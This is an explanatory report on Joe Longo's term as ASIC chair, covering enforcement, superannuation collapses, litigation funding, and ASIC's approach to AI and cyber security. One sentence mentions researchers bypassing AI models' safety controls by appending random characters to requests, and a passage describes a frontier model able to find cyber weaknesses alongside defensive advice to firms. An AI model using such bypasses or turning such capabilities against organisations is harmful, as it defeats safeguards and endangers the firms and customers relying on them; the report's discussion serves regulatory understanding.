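Longo's other large markets project dealt with where companies raise money. More companies were using private markets, such as loans from investment funds, instead of listing shares publicly. In November 2025 he launched a roadmap intended to help both public and private markets grow. Longo (2025) said in *Supplementary Budget Estimates Senate Economics Legislation Committee, Opening Statement, 3 December 2025* that ASIC wanted to be "backers, not blockers" of investment. ASIC still included poor practices in private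 credit on its enforcement list for 2026.

In November 2024 he began a program to simplify regulation, with a consultative group drawn from business, consumer groups, Treasury and academia. He also wanted the government to revive an expert committee on company law that had lost its funding in 2014. ASIC's output shows how difficult the task is. It issued 49 new or revised regulatory guides and 87 information sheets in 2024–25, up from 30 and 34 the year before. This gave businesses more to read, but not necessarily more complicated rules, since some of the documents explained new laws, such as credit rules for buy now, pay later firms.

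In superannuation, ASIC pursued large funds for failing their members. Cbus, for example, had to pay $23.5 million over delays in handling death benefits and insurance claims. The collapse of the Shield and First Guardian Master Funds was more damaging. Salespeople offered the public free checks of their superannuation, and many people then moved their retirement savings into high-risk investments. Longo called the two investigations the most complex in ASIC's history, and nearly 50 people were working on them by December 2025.

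ASIC sued businesses at every stage of the chain, including financial advice firms, a firm that found customers for them, and the research house that rated Shield. By June 2026, it had 14 proceedings against 26 defendants, including every superannuation trustee that had offered either fund on its platform (Court, 2026, *Additional Budget Estimates, Opening Statement, Senate Economics Legislation Committee, 5 June 2026*). More than $400 million had gone back to investors. Longo preferred to ban unlicensed people from promoting superannuation in the first place.

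### Critics and the cost of litigation

The Senate ordered an inquiry in October 2022 into whether ASIC had the capacity to investigate and act on reports of misconduct. According to ASIC, the committee had not reported by the end of June 2024. In September 2025 Bragg complained that the government had not responded, a criticism aimed at Treasurer Jim Chalmers at least as much as at Longo. The question of how many reports lead to no action was also familiar to Longo from his years as head of enforcement. ASIC said it could not take enforcement action in every instance and had to choose the cases with the most effect.

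Business critics had nearly the opposite complaint. Some lawyers and executives told Patrick that ASIC had become too interested in publicity and not interested enough in innovation. A barrister said it should not pursue companies for "puffery ads", a reference to ASIC's campaign against greenwashing, which had brought in $30 million in penalties. This is not a strong example, because one of those penalties fell on a superannuation fund over its investments in a casino operator and a coal miner, which would matter to members who chose a fund on ethical grounds.

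In his last speech, Longo answered people who wanted ASIC to be quieter or to make deals in private. He said public confidence in the agency had fallen after the royal commission and people needed to see the rules enforced. His argument justifies public court cases and press conferences about them, but it is a weaker defence of headline statistics with convenient base years, which critics reasonably question.

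Patrick also credited Longo with ending ASIC's reputation as a "lumbering bureaucracy". The average civil matter, however, became slower, taking 26 months from investigation to judgment in 2020–21 and 46 months in 2023–24. Most of the added time came after ASIC had filed its case. The average wait for a civil decision rose from 13 to 27 months, while the average investigation went from 13 to 15. A specialist insider trading team formed in 2024 finished its first case much faster, within 16 months of the offence.

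The win rate in civil cases fell as well, from 93 per cent in 2020–21 to 82 per cent in 2023–24. The greater risks that Longo had asked ASIC to take could explain the fall, but so could weaker cases. Two later cases had mixed results. A court rejected ASIC's case against seven non-executive directors of the casino company Star but found that two executives had breached their duties. Longo called the outcome against the car lender Money3 "somewhat of a mixed bag" and said ASIC would keep testing the lending laws.

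By the end of his term, Longo was stressing the limits of litigation. He told parliament in May 2026 that "we cannot litigate our way out of every problem" and compared litigation to a rear-view mirror. The Shield and First Guardian cases support his point, since even successful lawsuits came after people had lost their savings. He had held some version of this view since 2021.

Money also limited ASIC's enforcement work. ASIC pays for its largest cases from the Enforcement Special Account, and Longo warned that by 30 June 2026 the balance would fall to the minimum needed in case courts ordered ASIC to pay other parties' costs. He blamed government savings measures and the number and complexity of cases. *ASIC sounds alarm on dwindling enforcement fund* (Libatique, 2026) reported that without more money, ASIC might have to scale back or defer cases. The account had run down despite record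 penalties, and ASIC was asking the government to top it up.

### Departure

Longo told the head of Treasury in June 2025 that he would not seek an extension, and formally told Chalmers in September. He gave no reason in his public statement, which described the appointment as a chance to "rebuild and renew the agency". In the Australian Treasury's *Process underway to appoint new senior leadership of ASIC and APRA* (2025), Chalmers thanked him and announced a search for a successor.

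The government chose Court, who took over on 1 June 2026. At her first hearing as chair, four days later, she credited Longo with a "significant and lasting contribution". In her opening statement she listed new budget money for company registers and the oversight of investment schemes, but none for the enforcement account.

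## How technology and AI came onto ASIC's agenda

### Old systems and little money

The first technology problem of Longo's term was inside ASIC. In 2022 the FRAA called for "a substantial uplift" in ASIC's data and technology, and said ASIC would have to change its culture to benefit from the investment.

Staff were blunter, and 34 per cent of them thought ASIC had the right technology to identify threats and harms, according to iTnews' *ASIC needs 'substantial' IT, data and culture overhaul*. A new customer database was supposed to show all of ASIC's dealings with a firm in one place, but staff found it so cumbersome that they saw it as an obstacle to surveillance. Surveillance teams made little use of a central data store, partly because it held little data. Senior executives nevertheless believed that ASIC had turned its technology spending into results. Four months before the release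 of ChatGPT, one survey comment said that surveillance usually found the obvious problems and missed technical ones, such as those arising from AI.

The FRAA blamed years of underinvestment and noted that the government sets ASIC's capital budget. The minister for financial services, Stephen Jones, encouraged ASIC to consider the recommendations but did not mention extra money.

The initial funding, in the 2024 federal budget, was for cyber security. That June, Longo told parliament that ASIC was in "a digital arms race" with the firms and wrongdoers it dealt with (Garaca Djurdjevic, 2024, *ASIC hopes to elevate regulatory outcomes with digital drive*). ASIC had seized and reviewed 2.6 million documents in the previous year, and investigators did much of the sifting by hand. Longo wanted a single view of each company, and software that could connect new evidence with data ASIC already held.

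### RI Advice

ASIC already had a court ruling that would shape its approach to AI. In August 2020, before Longo's term, it sued the financial advice firm RI Advice. Clifford Chance's *Cyber on ASIC's mind* (2022) describes the lawsuit as ASIC's first against a company over inadequate cyber security. ASIC relied on a licensee's general duties to provide services efficiently, honestly and fairly, and to have adequate risk management systems.

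On 5 May 2022 the Federal Court declared that RI Advice had breached both duties. Nine incidents pointed to serious defects in how the firm detected and managed cyber risks, according to DLA Piper (2022). The court also ordered the firm to hire an expert to identify any further measures it needed (ASIC, 2022). But the parties had settled before trial and agreed on the declarations, so the judge did not hear full argument on how far the duties extend.

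The two duties do not refer to any particular technology. If a licensee can breach them by neglecting its computer security, it can presumably also breach them by neglecting a model it uses to decide who gets a loan.

### "Is this enough?"

In *We're not there yet*, a speech to a University of Technology Sydney symposium in January 2024, Longo rejected the idea that AI was a "Wild West" and said that licence obligations and directors' duties already applied to it. He had said much the same about the internet in 1998, but this time he also asked whether existing law was enough, and said he was not sure.

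His main example was a person struggling with bills whose credit score depends on an AI model. The model may be unintentionally biased against vulnerable borrowers. The borrower may not know that the lender used AI, and so may not know there is anything to appeal. The lender may be unable to tell whether the score was biased or a fair assessment based on more data than a person could use. Under existing laws, a court could punish the lender if someone proved discrimination, but those laws might not prevent the borrower from being refused the loan in the first place.

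Longo also doubted some of the proposed remedies, and he offered none of his own. One was to give an AI system a "constitution", a set of written principles to follow, but researchers had bypassed the controls on several models by adding random characters to their requests. Another was to require a risk assessment before a firm used AI, which he thought would help only if it dealt with the questions he had raised.

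He also mentioned a case ASIC was already running against two subsidiaries of the insurer IAG. ASIC (2023) alleged that they had misled home insurance customers about loyalty discounts. The companies renewed more than one million policies between January 2017 and December 2022 under the SGIO, SGIC and RACV brands. They used an algorithm, which Insurance News' *ASIC seeks IAG financial penalty over loyalty discounts* calls a "Demand Model", to estimate how likely each customer was to renew at different prices. They gave larger relative price increases to customers who were likely to stay, then applied the discount.

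Suppose two neighbours each pay $1,000. The algorithm raises the price to $1,030 for the one who might leave and to $1,100 for the loyal one. A 10 per cent loyalty discount then cuts the loyal customer's price to $990, which is $40 less than the neighbour pays. A 10 per cent discount on the neighbour's price would have saved the loyal customer $103.

The subsidiaries deny misleading customers and said they would defend the case, according to Capital Brief's *ASIC sues IAG units for allegedly misleading home insurance customers*. The liability hearing ended on 1 May 2026, when Justice Anderson reserved judgment. ASIC had recorded no decision by the end of August.

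The case is mainly about whether the insurers kept a promise, so it may not settle much about AI in general. But its timing supports Longo's doubt about prevention, because the earliest disputed renewals date from 2017 and the court had still not ruled on them nine years later.

### Known risks and scams

In his May 2024 *Opening remarks at the ASIC UTS AI Regulators Symposium*, Longo (2024) called the idea of sentient technology overrunning humanity "the stuff of nightmares – and science fiction". He said such fears should not distract regulators from known risks, such as the use of AI to run scams on a large scale, and that reducing those risks would also help prevent the worst outcomes.

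That is a sensible order of work for a financial regulator, but one of his supporting arguments was weak. He said that AI could "by definition" be understood because people had made it. Four months earlier he had quoted Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, admitting that nobody understood what goes on inside AI models. In May 2026 Longo said that even experts did not know how some models worked.

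Scams were a known risk, and ASIC had special funding to pay a provider to shut down scam websites. In June 2025 Longo told the Perth business audience that the total had reached 10,000. According to ASIC's transcript, he called the work "classic whack-a-mole stuff". At a conference in May 2026 the interviewer, ABC journalist Dan Ziffer, put the previous year's number at 12,000 and said he couldn't tell whether that was amazing or terrible. Neither figure measures how much money the takedowns saved, and scammers can open new sites.

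Longo said that technology was making scams more realistic and that much of the misconduct took place outside Australia. He had nearly fallen for two scams. In one, somebody posing as an assistant to the chair of IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, drew him in for about half an hour before he checked with his staff. He said the Reserve Bank and the major banks had spent years making payments faster and were now looking for ways to slow some down so that people would think twice.

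### Report 798

In October 2024, ASIC published *Beware the gap* (Report 798), its first study of how licensees used AI. It questioned 23 licensees in banking, credit, insurance and financial advice. They listed 624 uses of AI that were in operation or development in December 2023 and affected consumers directly or indirectly. ASIC examined every use in detail at firms that had few, and a selection at firms that had many. It also read the firms' policies and met with 12 of the firms in June 2024.

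ASIC defined AI broadly. It counted generative AI, which produces new text or images, and statistical models that firms had used for years, because an old model can also harm people if nobody supervises it properly. Generative AI made up 5 per cent of the uses in operation but 22 per cent of those in development. Fourteen licensees, or 61 per cent, planned to use more AI in the next 12 months, and the rest planned to keep their use steady.

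Most uses were cautious. A person usually checked the output, or the model worked within limits that people had set. Chatbots, for example, gave customers answers that staff had approved.

The written policies were weaker:

- Eleven of the 23 licensees had no AI policy that mentioned fairness or related ideas such as bias.
- Thirteen had nothing on telling customers when AI was involved.
- None appeared to have a specific process for customers to contest an AI decision.

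Few firms raised algorithmic bias until ASIC asked about it. Some used identity-check software developed overseas. They had considered that it might miss fraud, but not that it might wrongly reject some groups of Australians more often than others.

ASIC then compared how much AI each licensee used with how well it governed that use.

| AI use | Governance of AI | Licensees |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | Less mature | 2 |
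| Significant | More mature | 8 |
| Low | Less mature | 9 |
| Low | More mature | 4 |

The two licensees in the first row were ASIC's clearest examples of a "governance gap", in which a firm adopts AI faster than it updates its AI controls. Both were relatively small, and neither was using or developing generative AI. ASIC's warning was therefore mostly a forecast, though ASIC had reason to make it. Of the 14 licensees planning to use more AI, 13 were still improving their governance or only planning to, and just one appeared to have improved it in advance.

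At the January symposium, whose theme was "Bridging the governance gap", Longo used "governance gap" to mean the difference between existing regulation and the regulation Australia needed. By October, ASIC was using the term for a failing inside firms, which licensees could fix without waiting for parliament.

One case resembled Longo's credit-scoring example. A licensee used an outside supplier's model to predict whether borrowers would default, and a borrower's score could lead to a refusal or a smaller loan. About ten months after the licensee began using the model, an internal report called it a "black box" and said the licensee could not explain how the variables affected an applicant's score. The licensee kept using it for several more months before switching to a simpler model. ASIC did not test the outcomes of individual models, so it did not establish whether this one treated any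 borrower unfairly.

The sample has other limits. ASIC chose firms it thought likely to use AI and said they did not represent their industries. It left out trading, investing and back-office work. Three licensees reported more than 100 uses each, so they supplied at least 303 of the 624 and strongly influence the percentages of uses. The information was ten months old when ASIC published it. A later review covered part of the missing ground and found 70 per cent of market intermediaries using AI, according to Public Spectrum's *Reinforcing oversight through smarter data analytics*.

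In the foreword, Longo supported the government's plan for mandatory "guardrails", rules requiring testing, transparency and accountability where AI posed high risks. He told licensees not to wait for them. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government chose to rely mainly on existing laws and regulators instead of introducing the guardrails. This left ASIC with the same general duties, and Longo had questioned how well they could prevent harm.

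### Frontier AI and cyber security

In June 2025, eight months after the study, Longo told the Perth audience, "I'm still trying to understand AI and its implications". He thought the stakes were "pretty high", but named cyber security as the toughest issue he faced.

By the following May the two subjects had merged. Anthropic had developed Claude Mythos, an AI model that is very good at finding weaknesses in an organisation's cyber defences. Longo told Ziffer on 7 May 2026 that the consequences would be "serious and immediate" if people did not get a grip on it, according to ASIC's transcript (2026). Two weeks later he said that a bank could fail or a utility stop working if such a model got into the wrong hands, and that the topic hadn't existed six weeks earlier. That is a problem for his 2024 advice to concentrate on known risks, because new models can introduce new ones very quickly.

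On 8 May Commissioner Simone Constant wrote to licensees and company directors about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the time. The letter, published by ASIC (2026), said that these models made sophisticated attacks faster and put them within reach of more people. They could also make it easier to combine several small weaknesses into one serious breach. Constant told firms to act now, mainly by doing familiar things well:

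- Identify the systems that matter most and limit who has access to them.
- Install security updates promptly, and plan for the difficulty of testing updates that may arrive daily.
- Assume that an attacker will get in, and design systems to stop the attacker moving from one to another.
- Practise the response to an incident, and manage the risks from outside suppliers.
- Use AI for defence where appropriate, for instance to find flaws in software before release.

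Constant asked that boards discuss the letter and look for evidence such as test results and audit findings, instead of relying on assurances from managers. The letter created no new rule. It cited ASIC's case against FIIG Securities, which a court had ordered to pay $2.5 million over cyber security failures. Six years after suing RI Advice, ASIC was still relying on general licence duties, but it could now cite a court-ordered penalty.

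The advice is reasonable because, as Constant noted, attackers often succeed through known weaknesses. It may be harder to follow at a small firm, where few people can test updates and doing so daily could take up much of their time.

### Encouragement and caution

Thirteen days after the letter, Longo urged the industry to adopt new technology faster. In *The unluckiest inventor in history*, Longo (2026) told a Tech Council of Australia event that the country risked a "lost generation" with a poorer standard of living if it did not take up new market technologies. He said the American insurer Lemonade used AI to process claims in under three seconds, while Australians were complaining about delays in car insurance claims. Automated financial advice could also help people who can't afford an adviser. He complained that about half the market had declined to take part in an ASIC survey on tokenisation,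 the recording of assets as digital tokens.

His examples make a good case for cheaper and quicker services, but they offer little support for the idea that a whole generation would be poorer without such services, and he did not estimate the loss.

At a panel discussion that day, someone asked how ASIC balanced innovation and trust. "I don't think it is a balance," Longo replied, according to ASIC's transcript. In his view, an innovation that people don't trust isn't working. But he also said regulators should be curious about "where the trade-offs are", implying that some exist.

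ASIC had found that Australian firms used AI cautiously, largely because people checked the results or set limits on the models. When Lemonade's system settles a claim in three seconds, nobody has time to review it first. Longo said such technology would need "appropriate safeguards" but did not say what they should be.

Longo wanted principles-based rules, which make firms accountable for how they use technology without prescribing the technology. Such rules last longer than detailed ones. The duties in the RI Advice case covered cyber security without an amendment, while a detailed AI code from early 2022 would probably have needed rewriting within a year. But a broad principle gives a firm little idea of what to do before something goes wrong. ASIC had itself criticised licensees whose AI policies contained guiding principles but no clear standards, and the same criticism can apply to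 legislation.

Longo partly answered this in his last statement to the parliamentary committee, when he said that ASIC needed timely information, "the powers to audit and test where it matters" and the ability to send the market clear signals. A regulator that can test a lender's model may find bias before it harms many borrowers. On those terms, a regulator can be both encouraging and cautious, but testing requires staff who understand the models. In 2022, only 29 per cent of ASIC staff said they could get expertise in emerging areas.

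### ASIC's own use of data and AI

Longo often called technology an "existential risk" to ASIC, meaning that an agency that failed to master it would become irrelevant. In 2025 he was pleased to be hiring an astrophysicist to run ASIC's data work. By May 2026 he could point to repairs to what he called "technology debt", including the human resources and payments systems. A new billing system was on the way, and the government had committed $97.3 million to the next stage of modernising the company registers.

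Longo told the Tech Council panel that ASIC had done a lot to embrace "some AI technologies", but did not name any. The clearest example of its ambitions was a supercomputing pilot with UTS's Human Technology Institute and the Pawsey Supercomputing Research Centre in Perth. The pilot was meant to test whether predictive methods could help ASIC detect misconduct earlier and choose which firms to examine. Longo called it a small illustration of what the agency was building, and gave no results. If ASIC comes to rely on such predictions, it will face the questions it put to licensees in 2024, including whether it can explain why a model flagged a particular firm.

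Longo also wanted to give a start-up one senior contact at ASIC from its first idea through to its licence. He said this would take a lot of resources, and he didn't know whether the agency could manage it.

He expected little change of direction under Court, who had worked on all of these initiatives with him. Her first months as chair have mostly matched that expectation. In September 2026 Court told the parliamentary committee that one of ASIC's five priorities for 2026–27 was "supporting resilient and innovative operations", though she did not mention AI in her opening statement. The government had asked ASIC to support economic growth and consider how its work affected small businesses and new competitors. Court said, much as Longo had, that strong regulation and growth were not opposing objectives.
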